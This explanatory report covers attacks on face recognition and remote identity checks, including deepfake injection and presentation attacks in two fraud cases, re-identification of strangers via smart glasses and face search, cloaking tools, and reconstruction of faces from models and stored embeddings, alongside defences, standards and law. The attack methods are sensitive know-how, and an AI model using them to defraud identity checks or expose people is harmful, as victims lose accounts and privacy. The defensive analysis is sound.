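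The court therefore established that the bank's document and face checks had accepted false images. It is less clear how the images reached the bank's system. Prosecutors said that he had "injected" false biometric data and used false videos, while the court, as quoted in the press, said only that he supplied manipulated images to the system. iProov (2026) says he did everything through the bank's mobile sign-up process, which asked applicants to upload a picture of their document and take a selfie. He may have replaced the camera's images, altered them inside the device or sent them directly to the server, and each method would need a different defence.

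### The arrest in Murcia

In August 2026 Spanish police announced the arrest of a man in Murcia who had allegedly tried to obtain digital certificates, which let their holders sign documents electronically, in other people's names. Police believe he wanted the signatures for later frauds. According to Europa Press' *Detenido al fallar la máscara facial de IA que utilizaba*, he presented a forged identity card in video identity checks while software changed his face to match its photograph.

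The alleged method combined both kinds of attack. The man held the forged card in front of a real webcam and used coloured lights to imitate a genuine card's security features, which was a presentation attack on the document check. The false face was an injection attack, because software changed the video between the camera and the call. During one call the software fell behind, the victim's face disappeared for barely a second, and the company's staff saw the man's real face.

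Police allege 38 attempts involving the identities of more than 30 real people. Biometric Update's *AI fraud pushes identity defenses toward IAD and continuous verification* (2026) gives the number of identities as 30. Police have not said how many attempts succeeded, according to Help Net Security's *Split-second deepfake glitch blows digital certificate fraudster’s cover* (2026). The man faces charges of falsifying official documents, but no court had tested the allegations when his arrest was reported.

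Without knowing how many attempts succeeded, nobody outside the investigation can tell which controls failed. Staff noticed the false face in one call, but they may have accepted it in others. The company had also reported a series of suspicious requests to the police, so it did not rely entirely on what staff saw on the screen. Biometric Update argues that injection detection could have protected the process. This is plausible, but it is unclear from the reports whether the company already used it.

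### Counting attacks

Statistics on this kind of fraud can be incomplete. In the Murcia case, one suspect accounts for 38 attempts, more than 30 victims and an unknown number of certificates. In the Amsterdam case, the court counted 47 successes, but the number of failed attempts is unknown.

Companies that sell identity checks often publish the number of attacks they have blocked. If the number rises from 1,000 to 3,000 in a year, there may be more attackers, or the same ones may be trying more often. The company may also have gained customers or improved its detector. The number leaves out successful attacks, so a company whose detector misses every attack would report none.

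Official figures need similar care. Biometric Update cites an Interpol report that AI played a part in 55% of cybercrimes reported in Africa in 2025, and says deepfake incidents there rose sevenfold between the second and fourth quarters of 2024. The 55% could include emails written with a chatbot as well as false faces. The sevenfold rise could be partly because more victims and companies recognised and reported deepfakes. The article also mentions a survey in which 12% of US fraud victims in 2025 had noticed a deepfake or other use of AI. That figure leaves out uses the victims didn't notice, and someone whose face a criminal used to open an account elsewhere couldn't have noticed at the time.

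### Securing the camera and the device

The most direct defence is to verify that the images came from a real camera. A phone can hold a secret key in protected hardware and use it to sign a statement about the device and the app running on it. The server checks the signature before accepting images. The protection is strongest if it extends to the camera, because otherwise an attacker with enough control over the phone could change the images before the app receives them.

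An attacker can respond by pointing an unmodified phone at a screen that shows the false video. This is a presentation attack, and a liveness check might detect it because the phone also records the screen's flatness and glare. A service needs the liveness check because trusted capture alone would accept a mask in front of a real camera. It still needs trusted capture because a liveness check might accept a good video that never passed through a camera.

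Many services also look for signs of tampering, such as a modified operating system, an emulator (software that imitates a phone) or a program posing as a camera. Haider, who works for a company that sells identity checks, writes in *Your liveness check passed. Was there ever a camera?* that an app installed on the phone can usually examine more of the device than a web page can. A bank that allows risky transactions through a browser should therefore ask its provider what the browser check can detect. Allgrove said that emulators mostly fail against injection detection, but that results vary a lot between methods.

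These checks run on a device the attacker controls, so the attacker can try to falsify their results. The checks can also flag honest people who modify their phones or use camera software to blur the room behind them. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime agency, lists the use of a third-party webcam plug-in during live verification as a warning sign, but Haider notes that the agency does not treat a single sign as proof.

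### Unpredictable challenges

A service can make recordings less useful by asking for something the attacker couldn't have known in advance. In one method that Schuckers described, the applicant's screen shows a series of random shapes, and the software checks that their reflections appear in the applicant's eyes in the right order. With eight possible shapes and four shown in a row, there are 8⁴ = 4,096 sequences, so a recording would almost never contain the right one. A similar check can flash random colours and measure how the light on the face changes.

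The attacker's screen also shows the shapes, so real-time face replacement doesn't have to guess the sequence. But as soon as the shape changed, the program would have to add the right reflection to each eye, within the same 33 milliseconds it has for its other work. Schuckers said the method "really raises the bar", and described it as one of many that appear to work. Biometric Update gives no error rates for it. Bright sunlight, thick glasses or a poor camera might hide an honest applicant's reflections. Blind applicants may find any challenge that depends on the screen harder to complete.

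If attackers get faster computers, processing delays like the one in Murcia should become rarer. Haider thinks asking staff to spot deepfakes by eye is unreliable and unfair. He suggests that they check whether the provider flagged the device or camera and whether the applicant's details are consistent, then decide whether to ask for more. They might request a new picture from a different device, call a phone number confirmed through another source, or invite the applicant to a branch.

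### Document chips

Modern passports and many identity cards contain a chip that stores the holder's photograph, digitally signed by the issuing country. An app can read the chip through the phone's short-range radio, and the server can check the signature. If anyone has changed the photograph, the signature won't match.

Checking the signed data in the passport's chip would have stopped much of the Amsterdam fraud. A copy of a passport sent to a supposed landlord doesn't include that data, and an altered photograph would fail the check. An attacker might still copy the data from a chip they had read, so many newer chips also hold a secret key that never leaves the chip and is used to prove that the chip is an original.

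The chip secures only d, the document side of the comparison. A thief with a stolen passport could read its chip with an ordinary phone and send a false video of the owner. Chip checks also exclude people whose documents have no chip or whose phones can't read one. If a service lets those people photograph their documents instead, attackers can use that option too.

### Signals from the session

Large-scale fraud leaves evidence outside the video. Investigators in Murcia linked the suspect to more than 320 phone lines on 24 devices, and few honest applicants have nearly that many. It is unclear from the reports how many of these lines he used in the identity checks. A company could check whether applications in many different names share a device, address or payment card. FinCEN's warning signs include a location or device that doesn't match the identity document.

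A careful attacker can use different equipment for each application, which makes the fraud slower and more expensive. The suspect in Murcia also hid his location with a virtual private network (VPN), a service that routes a user's traffic through another computer. Many honest people use VPNs too, so VPN use works better as one signal among several than as a reason by itself to reject an applicant.

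### Limiting what a new account can do

Haider recommends lower limits for new accounts and another identity check before the first large withdrawal or transfer. If a fraudster opens 47 accounts and moves €5,000 through each before the bank closes them, the total is €235,000. A limit of €500 per account during the first weeks would reduce that to €23,500, even if the face check failed just as often.

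In the Amsterdam case, criminals used the accounts to withdraw cash and to receive money from people deceived by callers pretending to be from their bank. A low limit would have reduced both. But low limits also inconvenience honest customers, such as someone who opens an account to receive their salary and pay a rental deposit.

Limits are harder to apply to a digital certificate, since its holder may be able to sign a loan agreement on the first day. A company that issues certificates therefore has more reason to make the initial check strict, or to confirm the request through a separate channel before the certificate becomes valid.

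### What the standards cover

A testing laboratory's certificate may cover only one of these threats. The table compares four documents that providers often cite, and is based partly on accounts by Haider and Biometric Update.

| Document | What it tests or requires | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 30107-3 | Sets out how to test detection of presentation attacks and report the results | Does not cover injection and sets no pass mark |
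| CEN/TS 18099 | Gives a European framework, published in late 2024, for testing detection of injection attacks | Does not cover presentation attacks |
| NIST SP 800-63-4 | Sets US guidelines for digital identity, which require independent evaluation of biometric systems and controls against injected or forged media | Sets requirements for a whole service and is not itself a laboratory test |
| FIDO Face Verification certification | Tests how often a system accepts the wrong person or rejects the right one, and includes requirements on injection | Does not require a laboratory to carry out injection attacks |

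The FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for its work on replacing passwords, has brought its rules closer to NIST's. Version 5.0 of its requirements raises the number of test subjects at Level 2 and allows fewer errors of both kinds.

ISO/IEC 30107-3 distinguishes two error rates: the share of attacks of a given type that the check accepts as real people, and the share of real people it rejects as attacks. Reporting each type of attack separately matters. A check that stops all 300 printed photographs in a test but accepts 20 of 100 masks has accepted only 5% of attacks overall, even though a criminal with a mask would succeed 20% of the time.

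If a laboratory tries 150 attacks of one type and none succeeds, it still can't rule out a true success rate close to 2%. At a 2% rate, the chance that all 150 attacks would fail is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5%. An attacker who can make 38 independent attempts at that rate has a 54% chance of succeeding at least once.

Independent error rates from 2025 and 2026 are scarce, especially for injection attacks on working services. Haider advises customers to ask which laboratory tested a product, when, on which platforms and against which attacks. Results for an iPhone app may not apply to the same company's web page. Haider's employer competes with the providers of these products, but his advice applies equally to its own.

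### Honest applicants who fail

Each extra check also rejects some honest applicants. If a service uses three checks and each rejects 2% of honest applicants, independently of the others, 5.9% will fail at least one. That is nearly 5,900 people out of every 100,000.

Letting people try again helps if they failed by chance, for example because they moved at the wrong moment. In that case, about 0.35% would fail both attempts. But if the cause is an old phone, an unsupported browser or a slow connection, the second attempt will probably fail too. More attempts also give an attacker more chances. An average rejection rate may hide much higher rates for people with cheap phones, so Haider recommends asking providers for the rate on each type of device.

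People who fail a remote check need another way to prove who they are, such as a visit to an office. Without one, a false rejection can do serious harm. Someone locked out of a tax or benefits service has no other provider to try, unlike someone rejected by a bank. In-person checks can also be fooled. Most of the phone lines linked to the Murcia suspect were registered under stolen identities, and police say ordinary shops sold the lines.

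## Identifying strangers and recovering faces from recognition systems

A harasser can use a correct face match to learn a stranger's name, and can then use the name to find a home address. Attackers can also recover private faces from a recognition system's outputs or stored embeddings.

### From a face to an address

In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, combined Meta's camera glasses with PimEyes, a website where anyone can search for a face. According to 404 Media's *Someone Put Facial Recognition Tech onto Meta's Smart Glasses*, their system, I-XRAY, automatically used a stranger's face to find their name, phone number and home address. Engadget's *Students used Meta's smart glasses to automatically dox strangers via Instagram streams* says I-XRAY also used a language model and could find relatives and partial social security numbers.

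None of this required a fault in the software. The photograph led to web pages showing the same face, the pages supplied a name, and public records connected the name to an address. This information was already available, but someone who saw the stranger in the street wouldn't have known where to look. Engadget notes that other cameras would also work. The main advantage of glasses is that people are less likely to notice they are being photographed.

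The students wanted to warn people and did not release their code. They published a video of the system identifying people who did not know about the test, but the press reports give no success rate. The LISNews headline *Meta smart glasses can be used to dox anyone in seconds* overstates the result. The article says I-XRAY failed on Joseph Cox, a reporter at 404 Media, because he had opted out of PimEyes. Opting out only prevents matches on PimEyes, and only people who have heard of the site will do it.

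### Harassment and unauthorised searches

Global Voices reported one of the clearest documented cases of harassment in April 2016. According to its report, users of a Russian message board took pictures of women who appeared in pornography and searched for them with FindFace, a service that matched faces to profiles on the social network VKontakte. They then sent the pictures to the women's friends and relatives. A face search doesn't notify the person in the photograph, so victims may never learn how a harasser found them, and known cases probably understate the problem.

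Clearview AI, an American company, sells face search mainly to police and other government agencies. Lupa.cz's *60 miliard tváří* explains that Clearview's programs copy pictures of faces from social networks, news sites and public registers, compute an embedding from each, and store it with a link to the source. The collection grew from over 3 billion images in early 2020 to over 60 billion by May 2025. The company says its service has helped investigators solve thousands of cases, including murders and crimes against children.

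Police officers can misuse face recognition even when only the police have access to it. Ars Technica reported in June 2024 that an officer in Evansville, Indiana, had resigned after an audit found that he had used Clearview for personal searches. He had disguised the searches by entering real case numbers. The audit caught him partly because many of his pictures came from social media, whereas investigators more often search for faces from security cameras. Requiring a case number is therefore a weak safeguard unless someone checks that the search belongs to the case.

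The New York Times reported in 2020 that Clearview had also let investors and their friends use its app, and that the billionaire John Catsimatidis had used it to identify the man his daughter was having dinner with.

In *clearview*, a collection of posts on the website Techdirt, Cushing and Masnick describe US Immigration and Customs Enforcement's spending on the service and discuss a leaked document that lists face recognition apps among the agency's tools. The posts are evidence of widespread use, but they don't establish that officers broke the agency's rules.

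### False matches in large searches

A larger database is more likely to include the right person, but it also contains more strangers who look similar. At a false match rate f of one in a million, a search of N = ten million faces produces ten false matches on average. The chance of getting at least one is 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ, or more than 99.99%.

Suppose the database also contains one photograph of the right person, and the system has a 90% chance of matching it. On average, a search then returns 0.9 correct matches and ten false ones, so about one result in twelve is correct. The correct one will often have the highest score, which makes the search more useful than this ratio suggests. But if the person isn't in the database, every match is false, and a system like I-XRAY might attach somebody else's name and address to the stranger.

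At the same threshold, a search of 60 billion images would produce 60,000 false matches. A service this large has to show only the best few results or use a much stricter threshold, which would miss more correct matches in blurred or old pictures.

These calculations assume that every comparison is equally likely to produce a false match, but the likelihood varies. Relatives are more likely to match each other than two people chosen at random, and the British police tests found large differences between demographic groups. A database may also hold dozens of pictures of one person. If that person resembles the stranger, a search may return many false matches under the same wrong name, and an investigator could mistake the repetition for confirmation.

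In November 2022 police in Georgia arrested Randal Quran Reid for thefts in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited. He spent almost a week in jail. The New York Times reported that a Clearview search had led investigators to him. Clearview describes its results as leads that need supporting evidence. Investigators do need such evidence, but a witness who picks the same face from a set of photographs adds little, because the software chose that face for its resemblance to the suspect.

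### Face recognition in smart glasses

Meta is considering a similar feature for its own glasses. MacRumors' *Meta Plans 'Name Tag' Facial Recognition for Ray-Ban Smart Glasses* (2026) relays a New York Times report that Name Tag would let wearers identify people and get information about them from an AI assistant. Meta was deciding whether to limit it to people the wearer already knew on one of Meta's services or include strangers with public accounts on sites such as Instagram. It reportedly did not plan to let wearers look up everyone they met.

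Even the first option would give face recognition to far more people than a student project would. The company that makes the glasses with Meta sold more than seven million pairs in 2025. *Meta's smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026) describes a WIRED investigation that found code for the feature in Meta's companion app in June 2026. The feature did not appear to be switched on, and Meta said it was still exploring the technology.

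Meta responded to concerns about I-XRAY by saying that a small light on the glasses shows when they are recording. This is a weak safeguard, because people across a street may not see the light or know what it means. Horne mentions reports of people physically disabling it. Limiting which faces the service will identify would protect strangers better, since the wearer can't change that limit by altering the glasses.

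### Laws on collecting faces

Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, an ordinary photograph becomes biometric data when software computes an embedding from it to identify the person. Lupa.cz explains that companies may process such data only if one of ten exceptions applies, such as explicit consent, and argues that Clearview meets none of them. Regulators in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands have each fined Clearview at least €20 million. Clearview has not appointed the EU representative that the law requires, which makes the company harder to pursue.

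Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also banned AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping, which means automatically copying images from the internet or CCTV without looking for particular people. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban applies to creating or expanding a database, so the GDPR may be more useful against someone who only keeps and searches an existing one.

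The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and Clearview have disputed for four years whether UK law applies to the company. The ICO fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022 and ordered it to delete data about UK residents. A tribunal overturned the decision in 2023, a higher tribunal sided with the ICO in 2025, and Clearview appealed again. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) gives the dates of the latest hearing as 19 to 21 October 2026.

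UK data protection law can apply to a foreign company if it monitors the behaviour of people in the country. Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that Clearview denies doing this and says the deletion order could end its business. A person's face doesn't show where they live, so the company may have no reliable way to delete only British residents' images. The campaign group Privacy International argues that working for foreign police does not exempt Clearview from UK law.

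In the United States, much of the litigation relies on an Illinois law that requires consent for collecting biometric data but exempts government contractors. In 2022 Clearview AI settled a case brought by the American Civil Liberties Union and agreed not to offer its database to most private companies. Clearview emphasised that it would pay no damages and could still serve government agencies.

In July 2026 a federal appeals court cancelled a separate settlement that would have given people whose photographs Clearview had collected a 23% stake in the company instead of cash. The judges said a representative of the nationwide group should have agreed to such "meager" benefits first (Wood, 2026, *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*). They also thought the deal had been designed largely to preserve the lawyers' chance of a large future payment (Bilyk, 2026, *Clearview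 biometrics settlement tossed; Lawyers didn't represent everyone involved, judges say*).

### Altering photographs before posting them

People can also try to make their photographs useless to a face search company. *Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that makes small changes, called a cloak, to each picture before its owner posts it. This is poisoning used in self-defence. The owner hopes the company will collect the altered pictures, learn a false version of their face, and fail to recognise them in an ordinary photograph taken later.

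The program chooses another person whose embedding is very different from the owner's. Let f(x) be the embedding of the original picture x, and f(t) the embedding of a picture of the other person. The program looks for a cloak c that minimises

‖f(x + c) − f(t)‖, while keeping the visible change below a limit ρ

A human still recognizes the owner in the cloaked picture, but the network computes a face that resembles the other person's. If a security camera later photographs the owner, the new picture might have a similarity of only 0.2 to the cloaked photographs and 0.3 to those of a third person. A system that always picks the closest match would choose the third person, and one that requires a similarity of at least 0.6 would find nobody.

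Cloaking worked every time when the researchers and the simulated company used the same network. It worked less well when their networks differed, so the researchers trained their own network to react less to small changes and used it to design stronger cloaks. These protected the user in at least 95% of tests. The researchers also uploaded 50 cloaked photographs of one team member to three commercial services and tested each service on 32 ordinary photographs of the same person. The table shows how often each service failed to identify that person.

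| Service | No cloak | Ordinary cloak | Stronger cloak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Amazon | 0% | 34% | 100% |
| Face++ | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The test used only one person's face. Shan and colleagues also acknowledged that friends, employers and newspapers may post uncloaked pictures of the user. When half of the training pictures were uncloaked, the researchers could still protect the user over 80% of the time, but only by adding an invented second identity to draw matches away from the real one.

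### Photographs that nobody can change back

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, argue that cloaking cannot protect people in the long run. The user must choose a cloak before posting the picture and can't change the company's copy afterwards, while the company can keep that copy for years and apply each new network to it. A cloak therefore has to fool every future network for as long as the person's face stays recognisable. By contrast, someone who wears a pattern in front of a camera can adapt it to the system already in use.

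The researchers tested Fawkes and a similar tool, LowKey, on pictures of 530 celebrities. Against an older network, the cloaks raised the error rate for protected users from 8% to between 55% and 77%. The researchers then cloaked a public collection of faces with the same tools and trained the network to give each person's cloaked and ordinary pictures similar embeddings. The retrained network recognised cloaked users as accurately as anyone else. This required only access to the tools, which anyone could download or use online.

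A company could also wait for a better network. The original Fawkes, released in July 2020, substantially affected only the network it was designed against. An updated version from April 2021 worked on several others but failed against MagFace, a network published the month before. LowKey fooled MagFace but failed against a face recognition network that the researchers built from CLIP, OpenAI's general image model.

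Updating the tool didn't protect users whose older photographs had the original cloak. When half of a user's pictures had the original cloak and half had the new one, a network that the new cloak could otherwise fool completely had an error rate of only 6%. Even one uncloaked picture greatly weakened the protection. The Fawkes paper reported an 80% success rate, but it tested a classifier. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues used a system that looks for the single closest picture, so one uncloaked photograph can be enough to identify the user. They considered their system more realistic for a large search service.

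The experiments used well-organised celebrity pictures, which may have made recognition easier. But the argument about timing doesn't depend on those conditions, and it is even stronger for people who posted uncloaked photographs before cloaking tools existed. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also warn that someone who trusts a cloak may post pictures they would otherwise have kept private. They conclude that people need laws that restrict face recognition.

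### Newer cloaks and how researchers test them

Recent papers propose stronger cloaks and report more problems with the old ones. *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* (2025) reports that updating Fawkes to work on more systems had only a weak effect. *Asymmetric Invertible Threat* (2026) reports that early cloaks work poorly after common changes to an image, and describes a protection trained against a simulated attacker who tries to restore the original face. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (2026) reports that its method protected users an average of about 87% of the time across six networks.

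A cloak may not achieve such high figures against an ordinary recognition system. Most systems locate the eyes, nose and mouth, rotate and resize the face to a standard position and size, and crop out the rest of the picture. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, examined 13 methods and found that only one had been tested on faces aligned this way. Others were tested on the whole photograph or a simple crop. Resizing the face differently can blur or shift the cloak's fine pattern until it has little effect.

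The table shows the average success rate of two kinds of cloak against three modern networks that neither cloak was designed to defeat. A cloak succeeded if the altered picture no longer matched the original.

| Cloak | Whole photograph | Aligned face |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 40.9% | 1.9% |
| Standard method, designed for aligned faces | 56.8% | 47.3% |
| The researchers' earlier method | 75.5% | 35.1% |
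| The earlier method, designed for aligned faces | 93.0% | 83.9% |

Designing the cloak for aligned faces restored much of the protection. The difference also appeared on Face++, where the usual test suggested that one cloak would work 72% of the time, but the service failed to match only 13% of the pictures. The realistic test also lowered the score of the researchers' own earlier method, which they had reason to favour. Their results show that a well-designed cloak can fool some current networks, but a company could still keep the picture and try again with a later network.

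### Recovering training faces

A trained network may retain information about the faces in its training data, much as a language model can retain a private sentence. In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015) recovered faces from networks that gave a probability to each person on a fixed list. The attacker knew a person's name but had no picture of them. A program repeatedly adjusted an image's pixels to raise the probability the network assigned to that name. The same kind of search can produce glasses that fool face recognition.

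The researchers also tested whether people could recognise the reconstructed faces. Using the best reconstructions, skilled online workers picked the right person from a set of photographs with 95% accuracy. But the networks were small and simple, and were trained on photographs of only 40 people, taken in similar conditions. In a larger network, changing pixels freely can produce meaningless patterns that still receive a high probability. Later methods avoid this by searching only among realistic faces made by an image generator.

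Fredrikson and colleagues found that rounding the probabilities made the attack much harder, because the rounded values no longer showed whether a small change had helped. Returning only a name would reveal even less. Neither measure helps if an attacker has a copy of the network and can calculate the exact values.

### Rebuilding a face from a stolen embedding

Han, Li and Denzler (2026), in *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, show that an attacker can reconstruct a face from its embedding, the list of numbers a recognition network computes from a photograph. A company that deletes customers' photographs but keeps the embeddings therefore still puts their faces at risk. The attacker in the paper has stolen an embedding and can also submit pictures to the network that produced it and see the embeddings it returns.

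The researchers used an existing image generator that creates a face from an embedding, but the generator takes embeddings from a different network. They therefore ran public photographs through both networks and trained a small program M to convert one kind of embedding into the other. If a photograph has the embedding u in the stolen format and v in the generator's format, training minimises the average of ‖M(u) − v‖². The attacker can then convert a stolen embedding and generate a realistic face in under three seconds.

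The researchers tested the faces on four other recognition networks, using thresholds that accepted one stranger in 100. The first three rows of the table cover embeddings without extra protection, including one from a network designed to hide visual details of its input. The next three cover protected embeddings from that network. The last row covers photographs cloaked with Fawkes before an ordinary network computed the embedding.

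| Source of the embedding | Average acceptance | Range across the four networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network IRSE50 | 84% | 66% to 99% |
| Ordinary network IR152 | 77% | 58% to 95% |
| Privacy-preserving network HFCF | 83% | 67% to 98% |
| HFCF with MLP-Hash | 66% | 55% to 82% |
| HFCF with SlerpFace | 28% | 8% to 79% |
| HFCF with PolyProtect | 20% | 6% to 50% |
| IRSE50, photograph cloaked with Fawkes | 48% | 19% to 97% |

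Hiding details of the input gave almost no protection, because the embedding still had to distinguish one person from another. The acceptance rates would probably be lower at a bank or border, where the threshold should be much stricter than one in 100. An attacker would also have to get the image past a liveness check, perhaps by replacing the camera's feed.

### A likeness or a successful match

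Han and colleagues measured whether other networks accepted the faces, but did not test whether people recognised them. A thief could use an image that passes a face check to get into an account, even if it looks wrong to the victim's family. A recognisable likeness is a separate risk, because it could expose somebody's identity even if it scores just below the threshold.

If several independent networks accept a reconstructed face, that is some evidence that it resembles the victim, since they are less likely to make the same mistakes. Acceptance by only one network is much weaker evidence. With SlerpFace, one network accepted 79% of the reconstructed faces, but the other three accepted between 8% and 15%. Good likenesses should have had higher acceptance rates across all four. To measure likeness directly, researchers could show people who know a victim the reconstruction alongside generated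 faces of similar age and appearance, and ask which looks most like the victim.

Even a poor reconstruction can reveal private information. Han and colleagues found that images made from incomplete embeddings could still show a person's apparent sex or race. Their method recovered the general structure of the face even when half of the embedding's numbers were missing. Splitting an embedding between two servers therefore gives only partial protection if a thief can reach one of them.

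### Protecting stored embeddings

The methods in the table transform an embedding before storing it, ideally using secret numbers chosen separately for each person. The system applies the same transformation to the embedding of a new picture and compares the result with the stored version. If a thief steals the stored version, the company can choose new secret numbers and replace it, even though the person can't change their face. The company should store the secret numbers separately from the transformed embeddings so that one break-in doesn't expose both.

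MLP-Hash did worst in the test, but the researchers used the same secret numbers for everyone, and the method is meant to use different ones for each person. Their program could therefore learn one transformation and reverse it for every victim. PolyProtect, which had separate secrets for each person, did much better. The result is strong evidence against reusing secrets across people, but weaker evidence about MLP-Hash when it is used as intended.

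Homomorphic encryption lets a server compare embeddings without decrypting them. Han and colleagues say it needs much more computing and can make recognition less accurate. It also stops protecting the data if a thief gets the key. For verification, a company can avoid a central collection by keeping each embedding in protected hardware on the user's phone. A police force or search service can't do this, because it has to compare each new face with everyone in its database.
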